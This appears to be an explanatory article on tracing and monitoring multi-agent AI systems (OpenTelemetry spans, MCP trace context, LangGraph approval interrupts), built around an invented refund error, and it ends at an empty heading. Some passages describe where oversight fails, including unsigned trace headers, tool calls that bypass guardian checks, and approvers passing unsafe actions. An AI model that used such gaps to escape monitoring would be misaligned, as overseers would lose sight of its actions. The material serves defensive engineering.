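# Tools for Monitoring and Tracing Multi-Agent AI Systems

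## What a trace of several AI agents records, and who needs it

Tools for monitoring and tracing multi-agent AI systems record what several AI programs do while they work on a task together. People can use the record to follow the work as it happens or reconstruct it later. The final answer alone shows little about how the programs reached it. Most of the vocabulary for describing these records comes from software engineering.

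An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, such as a database search, reading the result, and repeating until it decides the task is done. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, delegate work, or share files or data. Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent splits a user's question into parts and starts several subagents that search at the same time. An orchestration framework is the software that runs the agents, passes work and messages between them, and keeps the state of the run.

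A log is a timestamped message that a program writes as it runs. Logs usually lack context, such as which part of the program called the code that wrote them, according to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. A span gives more context. It records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, along with its start and end times, its attributes (such as the model's name or the text sent to it) and its parent, which is the operation that started it. A trace is all the spans of one run. The spans share an identifier, and their parent links form a tree with the original request at the root.

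A transcript is the ordered messages, tool calls and results of an agent's run, as a reader sees them. Usage is loose, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. The difference hardly matters for one agent, but it matters when several work at once, because a transcript runs from top to bottom and their actions have no single order.

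### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund on order 7731. A coordinator agent hands the request to a records agent, which looks up the price, and then to a payments agent, which sends the money. The customer paid £48, but the records agent misreads the price as £480, and the payments agent refunds that amount.

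The table shows the run as a tree of seven spans, with arrows for depth and times in seconds from the start. It omits some routine model calls.

| Span | Parent | Time | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinator agent | none | 0.0–13.0 | Customer's request to refund order 7731 | "We have refunded £480." |
| ↳ 2. Records agent | 1 | 1.0–5.8 | Find the price paid for order 7731 | £480 |
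| ↳ ↳ 3. Tool call: order lookup | 2 | 1.9–2.3 | Order 7731 | Kettle, paid £48 |
| ↳ ↳ 4. Model call | 2 | 2.4–5.7 | Kettle, paid £48 | Price paid: £480 |
| ↳ 5. Model call | 1 | 5.9–7.0 | Price paid: £480 | Ask payments agent to refund £480 |
| ↳ 6. Payments agent | 1 | 7.1–12.0 | Refund £480 on order 7731 | Refund sent |
| ↳ ↳ 7. Tool call: send refund | 6 | 9.0–9.8 | £480, order 7731 | Success |

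A reader can trace the overpayment backwards. The refund tool (span 7) received £480 and sent £480. The payments agent got that figure from the coordinator, which got it from the records agent. Inside the records agent's part of the tree, the lookup returned £48 and the next model call produced £480. The parent links help only partly. They show which operation started which, but not that the figure passed from the records agent to the payments agent, because the two are siblings. To see where the figure came from, the reader has to compare outputs with later inputs. *AgentTrace* (2026), a method for finding the root causes of failures, automates this search. It builds a graph with links for sequence, messages and data, and follows them backwards from the point where the error appeared.

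Now suppose that each agent keeps its own log and nothing links the three. The payments agent's log shows an instruction to refund £480 and a successful payment of £480, so that agent did its job correctly. The coordinator's log shows that it received the figure £480 and passed it on. The figure £48 appears only in the records agent's log, and only if that log keeps the contents of tool results rather than just a line such as "lookup succeeded". Even then, the entry isn't marked as an error, shares no identifier with the payment, and on a busy day is surrounded by thousands of other lookups.

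Other faults do raise errors. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agent systems running, gives an example involving a different refund. A policy agent returns a field called "reason" where the refund service expects a "refund reason code". About a third of a second later the service rejects the request, and the error appears under the agent that made the call, although the fault lay upstream. The £480 refund raises no error, so it is closer to another of the survey's examples, in which an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it while every span completes successfully.

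The gap between cause and symptom can also be much longer than in a seven-span run. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an out-of-date memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. A trace makes it possible to find such a cause, but a person or program still has to look for it.

### From Google's servers to language-model agents

The tree of spans is older than language-model agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a tracing system that Google had by then run for over two years and that resembled earlier research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services. An engineer who noticed a slow search often could not guess which service was at fault, and might not even know which services had taken part, because other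 teams added and changed them from week to week.

Dapper gave each traced request an identifier and passed it along with every call from one program to the next, which engineers now call context propagation. Programs on different machines wrote their spans separately, and Dapper joined them afterwards by identifier and parent span. Google put the code for this into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already shared, so most developers didn't have to do anything to add tracing, but 73 applications needed some manual work because they passed control in unusual ways.

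Two of Dapper's design choices are poorly suited to agents. To protect privacy, it stored the names and timings of calls but not the data inside them, unless a developer chose to add some. Such a record would show the refund run as seven operations that finished normally in thirteen seconds, because the error exists only in the data. Dapper also kept only a sample of requests, and Sigelman and colleagues found that one in thousands was enough for many purposes. A sample that small works for studying typical delays, but it may not include the particular refund a customer disputes.

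Tracing tools built for language-model applications date from about 2023, the year *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives for Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, OpenLLMetry and others. By November 2024, *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) had surveyed 17 tools and found that all of them offered tracing, but most concentrated on model costs and prompts and gave little support for recording an agent's goals and plans.

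Dong and colleagues used the tools' documentation and some academic literature to draw up a list of what a trace should hold. An agent's span would contain spans for reasoning, planning, tasks, tool calls, model calls, evaluations and guardrails, which are rules that block or filter what an agent does. They had not yet tried the list on a working system, and they conceded that it might miss links and interactions between steps. That would be a serious omission for multi-agent work, since the £480 passed along such links.

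### The engineer, the supervisor and the auditor

The engineer who debugs the system wants to know why the records agent turned £48 into £480 and whether it will do so again. To find out, the engineer needs the exact prompt, the model version and its settings, and the lookup result as the model received it. The engineer also needs many runs to compare, because agents behave differently from one run to the next even on identical prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the state before and after each agent's turn, so that an engineer can replay a run up to the failure and inspect each step.

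Users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, and the team could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until it added full tracing to the live system. Some of the system's faults came from how it divided the work. After one vague instruction about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's search on 2025 supply chains. Each of those two runs could look reasonable on its own, so somebody has to compare them to see the duplication.

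A supervisor may have to intervene during a run and so needs the record while the run is happening, whereas an engineer can usually wait until the next day. In the refund example, 3.2 seconds pass between the records agent's answer and the payment, which is too little time for a person to read the spans and decide. The supervisor therefore needs an alert that shows the one discrepancy that matters, and a way to hold the payment until someone has approved it. Model settings and past runs are of little help in making that decision.

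Wang, Pei and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They ran an agent on 32 office-like tasks, three times each, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent pick the wrong order. Each update to an order left a permanent entry, so a later correction could fix the order but not erase the record of the mistaken change. They scored each run on whether the final result was correct and whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations.

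| Setting | Correct final result | No unsafe operation |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Detection and interruption during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% |

Repair after the run corrected nearly every result but did not improve safety. The unsafe runs that remained in the last row were those where the agent took an irreversible step before the next check. These figures probably overstate the benefit of live monitoring. The detector caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs, but it is unlikely to do as well on faults that occur naturally. Also, the interruptions came from a program watching one agent, whereas a human supervisor may have to follow a whole team.

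The auditor arrives weeks or months later, did not run the system, and may have reason to doubt those who did. The auditor can seldom replay the run, because the model or the order database may have changed since. The audit therefore depends on a record that covers the run, that the shop has kept for long enough, and that nobody has altered. The auditor needs proof that the record is genuine, which the engineer can mostly do without. In some cases, laws such as the EU AI Act also require the shop to keep the record for a set period.

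An auditor also needs evidence about authority, such as whether the payments agent was allowed to send £480 without approval and who set that limit. Dong and colleagues note that responsibility for an agent's behaviour is often split between its owner, the model provider and the tool providers. The agents' own account is not enough. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the agent. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund, an auditor would check the trace against the bank's ledger.

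These needs conflict with the customer's privacy. Anthropic reports that it also monitors its agents' decision patterns and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations, and that this helped it find root causes. Such monitoring could reveal an agent that starts far too many subagents. It would miss the £480 refund, which looks like any other until someone reads the order record.

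### Where, what and how to log

Before the run starts, someone has to decide what to record. The broadest guide to the options is a November 2026 survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, which covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It sorts ways of producing agent logs by three questions.

The first is where to log. A system can record the run as a whole, the individual calls to models and tools, or the communication between agents. Most of the approaches in the survey cover single calls well and communication less consistently. A record of a hand-off needs the identity of both parties and the link between them, as well as what each one logged. Without these, a reader of the refund example may find "asked for £480" in the coordinator's log and "received a request for £480" in the payments agent's log, and still not be sure that the two entries belong to the same request.

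What to log covers five kinds of information:

- the context of the run, such as which agents took part and in what state
- the inputs and results of each operation
- measurements such as time and cost
- any reasoning that the agent writes out
- the permissions under which it acted

The first three are common in existing logs, while reasoning and permissions are rarer. In the shop's case, an engineer would probably find the £48 and the £480, but an auditor might find nothing about who allowed the payment. Later analysis cannot faithfully restore evidence that the system failed to record at the time. Even a longer log may be insufficient, because what it needs to contain depends on the question someone will use it to answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues regard finding the smallest sufficient record for each purpose as an open problem.

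The survey distinguishes instrumentation inside the agent's software from interception at its boundary. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a different system from the root-cause method of the same name, uses instrumentation. It replaces each of an agent's public functions with a wrapper. When the agent calls the function, the wrapper writes a start event, runs the original code, and then writes either a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event. Other code records the model's prompts, answers and visible reasoning, and the agent's requests to databases and websites. All these records carry a trace identifier and a span identifier, so the misreading in span 4 would appear next to the lookup in span 3. The paper describes the overhead as low but gives no measurements.

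Interception works from outside the agent. A checkpoint between the payments agent and the bank, for instance, can record every payment request that passes through it, such as "£480, order 7731", even if the shop instrumented the payments agent badly or not at all. But the checkpoint doesn't cover the records agent, and it needs extra information to connect the payment with the run that produced it. Instrumentation captures that context but depends on the framework it sits in. Of the sixteen logging studies that Wang, Sun and colleagues compare, most use instrumentation, a smaller group uses interception, and only a few combine the two.

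## OpenTelemetry: a shared format for agent traces

Programmers can make an agent record its steps in any format they like. Suppose the shop built its own coordinator but bought the payments agent from another company. One records the language model's name in a field called "model", the other in a field called "engine". A search for every step that used a certain model would miss part of the run if it checked only one of those fields. The two agents' spans may not even share a trace identifier.

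OpenTelemetry addresses both problems. It began as a merger of two older tracing projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and provides code libraries, a protocol for sending data and agreed names for fields. It leaves long-term storage and display to other software. According to *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly digest from the monitoring company Datadog, OpenTelemetry "graduated" in May 2026, the highest maturity level at its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The part that covers AI agents is much less settled.

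### From the agent's code to a storage backend

When the records agent looks up order 7731, the instrumentation around the lookup calls an OpenTelemetry library to start a span. The library gives the span a new identifier, records the current time, and sets its parent to whichever span is already active. The instrumentation adds attributes, such as the tool's name. When the lookup returns, the library closes the span and passes it to an exporter, which sends it on in a common format, the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP).

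The spans can go straight to a backend, the software where people store and search them. OpenTelemetry's May 2026 tutorial *Inside the LLM Call* shows a coding assistant sending spans directly to a viewer on the same computer. Larger systems often put a Collector in between, a separate program with receivers that accept spans, processors that change or discard them, and exporters that pass them on to one or more backends. A processor might delete card numbers or translate old field names into new ones. The backend then assembles the spans into the tree.

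This route works better for studying past runs than for intervening in live ones. The library sends a span only after its operation has ended, so the coordinator's span, which started first, arrives last. By default, the library may also hold finished spans for up to five seconds to send them in batches. The payment came little more than three seconds after the misreading, so a monitor watching the backend may see the wrong figure only after the money has gone. A check that can stop the payment has to be in the agent's own software or in front of the payment tool.

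The Collector can also discard useful traces. Keeping every span is expensive, so some operators use tail sampling, in which a processor waits for a trace to finish before keeping or discarding it. A typical rule keeps traces that contain errors or run unusually slowly, so it would probably discard the trace of the £480 refund.

### What the conventions record about an agent

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI name each kind of operation and list the attributes its span should have. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the first three spans below and refers to a companion document for the fourth.

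- `create_agent` records the setting-up of an agent, usually on a remote service. It can hold the agent's identifier, name, version, model and standing instructions.
- `invoke_agent` records one request to an agent. It can hold the agent's identity, an identifier for the conversation, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and wrote.
- `invoke_workflow` records a process that groups the work of several agents, and holds the workflow's name.
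- `execute_tool` records one use of a tool, with the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

Each call to a model has its own span too, usually under the name `chat`.

The `create_agent` span is normally outside the run that an auditor is studying. The shop may have created its payments agent months before the refund. To learn the agent's original instructions, the auditor has to use the `gen_ai.agent.id` attribute to find that older span, if the shop still has it.

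The same team of agents can also produce differently shaped trees in different frameworks. Instrumentation should report `invoke_workflow` only if it can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI treats a "crew" as separate from its agents, so a crew gets a workflow span. Google's Agent Development Kit uses agents to direct other agents, so its instrumentation reports only `invoke_agent`. Because the shop's coordinator is also an agent, a count of workflow spans would miss its runs.

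OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes few attributes compulsory. In the version before workflows were added, every `invoke_agent` span must include the names of the operation and the model's provider, but it needs the agent's name only if that is available. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without naming any agent. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, has stricter requirements. Its users must include an agent name and a conversation identifier in each agent span, and they should give each agent in a team its own name.

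The instrumentation omits prompts, instructions and responses unless the operator opts in to recording them. They often contain personal data, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* attaches a warning to each of these attributes. The coding assistant in the May tutorial likewise omits tool arguments by default and records only details such as model names, token counts and durations.

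The table shows the refund's spans with real attribute names and invented values. Every span also has the attribute `gen_ai.operation.name`, which repeats the first word of the span's name.

| Span | Name | Default attributes | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent coordinator` | `gen_ai.agent.name`: coordinator; `gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_58 | `gen_ai.input.messages`: refund request; `gen_ai.output.messages`: "We have refunded £480." |
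| 2 | `invoke_agent records` | `gen_ai.agent.name`: records | `gen_ai.input.messages`: find the price paid; `gen_ai.output.messages`: £480 |
| 3 | `execute_tool order_lookup` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: order_lookup | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order 7731; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: kettle, paid £48 |
| 4 | `chat example-model` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 9; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop | `gen_ai.input.messages`: kettle, paid £48; `gen_ai.output.messages`: price paid £480 |
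| 5 | `chat example-model` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 31; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls | `gen_ai.input.messages`: price paid £480; `gen_ai.output.messages`: ask payments agent to refund £480 |
| 6 | `invoke_agent payments` | `gen_ai.agent.name`: payments | `gen_ai.input.messages`: refund £480; `gen_ai.output.messages`: refund sent |
| 7 | `execute_tool send_refund` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: send_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: £480, order 7731; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: success |

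Both £48 and £480 appear only in the last column, so neither a trace with default settings nor a Dapper trace would show the mistake. None of the spans would have an `error.type`, the attribute that marks a failed operation. If the shop records content, it has to protect the customer's messages, perhaps by keeping them in a separate store that fewer people can access and putting only a reference in the span. The conventions also let instrumentation shorten long messages, so the shop should check that the order details are still there.

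### Passing the trace identifier from one agent to the next

Inside one process, the library keeps track of the current trace by itself. Context propagation between processes needs a format that both sides understand. OpenTelemetry normally uses W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium that puts the information into a short line called `traceparent`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example:

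`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

Hyphens separate its four parts, which use hexadecimal digits.

- `00` is the version of the format.
- `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` is the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole run.
- `00f067aa0ba902b7` is the identifier of the span that is making the call. It becomes the parent of whatever the receiver records next.
- `01` is a set of flags. Here it tells the receiver that the caller may have recorded this trace, so that the receiver can do the same.

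Suppose that this line belongs to the refund run, and that the payments agent runs on its vendor's server.

1. The customer's message arrives without a `traceparent`, so the coordinator's library generates a trace identifier and starts span 1.
2. To call the payments agent, the coordinator starts span 6, which gets the identifier `00f067aa0ba902b7`.
3. The library writes the `traceparent` line into the headers of the web request to the vendor's server.
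4. The server's library reads the line, adopts the trace identifier, and makes span 6 the parent of its first span, which is span 7.
5. If the refund tool calls the bank, it sends a new `traceparent` with the same trace identifier but with span 7 in the third place.

Each server sends its own spans to the backend, so the line doesn't grow as the run gets longer. Two optional fields can travel with it. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing tools, and `baggage` holds values that the shop chooses, such as an order number. Baggage can reach every service further down the chain, including those run by other companies, so it is a poor place for personal data such as a customer's name.

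### What MCP fixed in July 2026

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. MCP messages can travel over the web, but they can also go to a program on the same computer, without web headers to carry a `traceparent`. Several toolkits had therefore begun to put the `traceparent` in `_meta`, a part of the message reserved for extra information.

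The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in `_meta`. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, some developers might otherwise have chosen a longer name such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and traces would have broken between systems that used different names. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that, with the names fixed, a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree.

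The rule covers the format of these fields "when present" but does not require anyone to send them. The official toolkits also differ in how much of the tracing they handle. In the Python toolkit, code by Kludex (2026) creates spans on both sides of a call and adds the `traceparent`. The Ruby toolkit, following the TypeScript one, guarantees only that the fields pass through unchanged, according to its change note, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*. Developers using the Ruby toolkit must still write or install code to create and connect spans.

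The same release removed sessions, which makes these fields more important. Previously, a server could group a client's requests by a session identifier. Each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and a server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection. An investigator without a trace identifier therefore has one fewer way to match requests.

MCP is also phasing out its own logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client that called it. The specification now recommends OpenTelemetry or, for programs on the same computer, the standard error output. The old feature can be removed from the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of deprecated features. Until then, a client that follows the new version receives log messages only if it requests them. If another company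 runs the shop's order database, the old feature could send the database's logs to the shop, whereas with OpenTelemetry that company decides where the logs go and the shop may have to ask for access.

### When one agent drops the header

If the vendor's server ignores the `traceparent` line, its library generates a new trace identifier, and span 7 becomes the root of a separate trace. The coordinator's trace has six spans and ends with a successful 4.9-second call to the payments agent. The other trace has one span, a successful refund. Both traces look complete and contain no errors.

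As with three separate logs, an investigator cannot trace the payment back to the customer's request. Nor can they follow the request forward to see what the payments agent did. The second trace may also be missing, because the lost header contained the flag for recording the run. Without that flag, the server applies its own sampling rule, which may keep only one trace in a hundred.

If both agents recorded the same `gen_ai.conversation.id`, a backend can still group the two traces, as Honeycomb does. But under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should record that identifier only when it is readily available, and a vendor's server may never have received it. Without a shared identifier, someone has to match the traces by time, order number and amount, which works only if the shop recorded content.

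The shop also has to notice when trace data is missing. OpenTelemetry (2026) warned in a November blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can search for `send_refund` spans that have no parent, since a refund should never start a trace. It can also detect spans that never arrived by comparing the number of refund spans with the number of refunds in the bank's ledger.

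### Still in development

OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support the claim, made on some websites, that the generative-AI conventions became stable in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gave their status as "Development" and said its transition plan would be updated before they were declared stable. In June, version 1.42 of the general conventions moved them to their own repository so that their editors could revise them without waiting for the general release cycle, as Datadog reported that month. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice, has replaced the old text.

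Wang (2026) found that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software company TrueFoundry. Neither Datadog's monthly summaries up to October nor the headlines on OpenTelemetry's blog up to mid-November list a stable release. The conventions are widely used anyway, but the names they define may still change.

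The conventions have changed before. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how spans hold the chat history, according to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026). To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry specified that older instrumentation should keep its old names by default and switch only when the operator opts in. Two agents in one trace can therefore use different names and both comply with OpenTelemetry's instructions.

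Such a mismatch can produce zeros on a dashboard without any error message, Groves (2026) warned in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, reviewed more than a dozen tools and frameworks in May 2026. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still used the older format unless the operator changed a setting. Another framework used the right names but sent every number as text, so a backend had to convert the token counts before adding them up. Groves advises users to inspect the raw spans and check them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list.

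### OpenInference and the losses in translation

OpenInference is a rival set of conventions from Arize AI, which makes the trace platform Phoenix. It predates most of OpenTelemetry's support for language models. Its spans also travel over OTLP, so an OpenTelemetry Collector can carry them, but the attributes have different names. For example, `llm.model_name` holds the model's name, and `openinference.span.kind` gives the type of operation.

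OpenInference has span kinds for some steps that OpenTelemetry's list of operations lacks, including guardrails, evaluators, and rerankers (which sort search results by relevance). It also has fields for the template behind a prompt and for an agent's place in a graph of the whole system. Its instrumentation normally records inputs and outputs unless the operator hides them, so a default trace of the refund would contain both £48 and £480. Recording this data is convenient for the engineer but increases the risk to the customer's privacy. OpenTelemetry has spans for creating an agent and running a workflow, and it distinguishes agents on remote services from those in the same process.

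Because of these differences, translating between the two formats loses information. If the shop adds a guardrail to block refunds above £200, OpenInference records the check as a guardrail span. A translator could relabel it as an OpenTelemetry tool call or leave it without an AI operation name. Either way, an auditor who searches the translated trace for guardrails would find none. An OpenTelemetry workflow span would probably become a "chain" in OpenInference, which also uses that label for ordinary connecting steps.

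Groves put OpenInference in the review's lowest rank because its adapter replaced OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` attributes with its own. A backend that expects the OpenTelemetry names would find none of them. The ranking measures how closely a format follows OpenTelemetry's conventions, not how useful its records are, and Datadog competes with Arize. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an option in Arize's repository to write both sets of names, along with tests against OpenTelemetry's list. Writing both preserves the OpenTelemetry names, but OpenTelemetry still has no term for a guardrail.

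Tools that accept the OpenTelemetry names can also lose structure. OpenLIT, which Groves ranked highly, attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes. In the refund example, spans 3 and 7 would no longer be separate operations with their own start and end times. A call can also appear twice if a framework and an add-on library both record it. Someone reading the trace could then see two `send_refund` spans and conclude that the shop paid the customer twice.

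### What a record of calls leaves out

The conventions describe single calls well, but much of what happens between agents either isn't a call or matters for reasons a call record doesn't cover.

Delegation is the closest to a call. Span 6 shows that the payments agent ran at the coordinator's request and, if content recording is turned on, the text of that request. But it has no field for the limits of the task or for whether the coordinator remained responsible for checking the result. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a small outside project, added its own fields for tasks and hand-offs, and contributors to OpenTelemetry have proposed an attribute that distinguishes calls by another agent from direct ones. A span also has only one parent. If the coordinator combined three agents' answers before paying, the payment span would not be a child of any of those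 agents' spans. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect spans in such cases, but the agent conventions don't specify how to use them to mark a hand-off.

Shared memory is harder to follow. Suppose the records agent saves "order 7731: £480" to a shared notebook on Monday, and another run uses that note to make a payment on Tuesday. The two runs have different trace identifiers. Version 1.41 of the conventions has an operation for retrieving documents but none for writing to a memory, so the Monday step would probably appear as a tool call. The recorded text might show the same figure in both traces, but an investigator would need to identify the note and its version to prove that Tuesday's agent read what Monday's agent wrote, and no standard attribute records those details.

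The standard attributes cover authority even less well. They do not include the payments agent's spending limit, who set it or any approval for this refund. The shop can add its own attributes, but an outside auditor's software won't be able to interpret them. A name in a trace also doesn't prove who acted. MCP clients report their own names, and the specification warns developers not to rely on them for security decisions. A `traceparent` has no signature, so any program that can send a request can attach that request to an existing trace. A later section covers signed agent records, which are meant to prove who acted.

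The Agent Observability Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, extends OpenTelemetry's traces with security events and calls for an inventory of the models, tools and other parts that make up an agent. It also defines points at which the agent must consult a separate "guardian" program, which can allow, refuse or change a step before the agent continues. In the refund run, the guardian could stop the £480 payment, and its response would show that a check took place. However, the guardian only checks a step when the agent's software consults it, so a tool call that bypasses those points would go unchecked.

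OpenTelemetry's conventions capture disagreement between agents least well. If the shop added a checking agent that read the price as £48, the tree would contain two successful `invoke_agent` spans with different outputs. OpenTelemetry can record an evaluation of an answer, such as a score and an explanation, so the checker's objection could be recorded separately. But if the coordinator overruled the checker and paid £480, the conventions have no field for the conflict or for the reason one answer prevailed. A reader would have to notice that the two figures differed and look for an explanation in the coordinator's messages, if the shop kept them.

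## LangGraph and AutoGen: frameworks that run agents and let people step in

A trace platform receives a copy of what the agents did, usually afterwards. An orchestration framework controls what happens next, because it carries out the agents' tool calls and hand-offs. In the refund example, the framework passes the £480 figure from the records agent to the payments agent. Before passing it on, the framework can show the figure to a person and wait for a response. It can also save the state of the run so that someone can return to that point later.

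LangGraph, from the company LangChain, organises a run as a graph of steps, while Microsoft's AutoGen organises it as messages between agents. This difference affects where a person can step in.

### LangGraph's graph and checkpoints

In LangGraph, a developer divides the work into nodes, which are pieces of code that may call a model, use a tool or contain a whole agent. The edges of the graph determine which node runs next. The nodes share a state, a set of named values such as the order number and the refund amount. Each node reads the state, does its work and returns any changes.

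A component called a checkpointer saves the run's state at each step. Each checkpoint belongs to a thread, which the developer gives an identifier. If the shop's server crashes after the price lookup, the run can restart from the last successful step, as LangChain explains. A checkpoint, unlike a span, holds the values the run needs to continue.

LangGraph's checkpoints don't include memory that several threads share, such as user preferences. LangGraph keeps that memory in a separate store, which LangChain describes as outside the graph's state. If the shop's agents used such a store as their shared notebook, going back to Monday's checkpoint would not restore Monday's notes.

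### An approval step before the payment

Suppose the shop builds its refund process from five nodes. `find_price` runs the records agent, `prepare_refund` runs the coordinator, `approve_refund` requests an employee's approval, `send_refund` runs the payments agent, and `reply` sends the customer a reply. The `approve_refund` node uses LangGraph's `interrupt()` function.

1. `find_price` writes £480 into the state, and `prepare_refund` adds a proposed refund of £480.
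2. `approve_refund` calls `interrupt()` with whatever information the developer chose for the approver.
3. LangGraph saves the state, stops the run and hands that information to the program that started it, such as the shop's staff website.
4. The run waits, for days if necessary.
5. The employee answers, and the website starts the graph again with the same thread identifier and the answer.
6. `interrupt()` returns the answer to the node, whose code sends the run on to the payment or to a refusal.

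LangGraph doesn't add any history or explanation to the request. If the developer passes only the pending action, the employee sees this:

```
action: send_refund
order:  7731
amount: £480
```

Nothing here looks wrong. A more useful request would also show where the amount should have come from:

```
action:           send_refund
order:            7731
amount:           £480
customer's words: "The kettle arrived cracked. Please refund order 7731."
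order record:     Kettle, paid £48
shop's rule:      Never refund more than the customer paid
```

Now the employee can see the mistake without opening a trace. But the second request is possible only if `find_price` saved the lookup's original result as well as the agent's answer. If it saved only "£480", the state doesn't contain the correct price, and the approver can't see it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an agent proposed. Half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

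| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

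Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised those facts and may have made no difference, because the 95% interval for its effect ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long over each decision as they did with the short description.

An approver can also correct a request by having the website send back an edited amount. Since LangGraph 1.2.12, the developer can define what a valid answer looks like, so the shop could accept 48 and reject "forty-eight".

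### Where an approval step can go wrong

When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line, so any code before `interrupt()` runs twice, as LangChain warns. If that code emails the customer to say a refund is on its way, the customer gets two emails. It would be worse if a model calculated the amount in that node, because the employee might approve £48 and the second model call might then produce £480. The shop's design avoids this by setting the amount in an earlier node, so the value the employee saw is already in the saved state.

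`interrupt()` pauses the run by raising an exception, which programs normally use to signal errors. If a developer wraps the node in code that catches every error, that code will catch this exception too. The request then never reaches the employee, and depending on what the code does next, the payment might go ahead without approval.

Conditions can change during a long pause. By Monday, another employee may have refunded the same order by hand. LangChain therefore advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again before acting, and to check that any permission still holds. A node can also fail after making the payment but before LangGraph records that the node has finished. Retrying the node would then pay the customer twice unless the bank or the refund tool recognises the duplicate.

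### Replaying and branching

Checkpoints let an engineer go back to an earlier point in a run, which LangGraph calls time travel. The engineer can replay the run from that checkpoint, or change some of the saved values and start a new branch.

For example, the engineer could open the checkpoint after `find_price`, change £480 to £48 and let the run continue. If everything then works, the fault is in the records agent, not the later steps. The original history stays beside the new branch, so an auditor can still see what happened the first time.

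LangGraph's "replay" reruns steps rather than playing back a recording. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results, but every later step runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services, so the results may differ. LangGraph also pauses for approval again, which gives the shop some protection. But going back to a checkpoint doesn't undo the first payment, and an engineer who approves the replayed request would send real money a second time. Engineers therefore need a test version of the refund tool when they replay runs.

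Where an engineer can restart a run depends on how the developer set up the graph. If the records agent is a graph inside the larger one, LangGraph by default treats the whole agent as one step. The engineer can rerun the agent from the beginning but cannot start between the lookup, which returned £48, and the model call that misread it. Starting there is possible only if the developer gave the inner graph its own checkpoints before the run.

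### AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework

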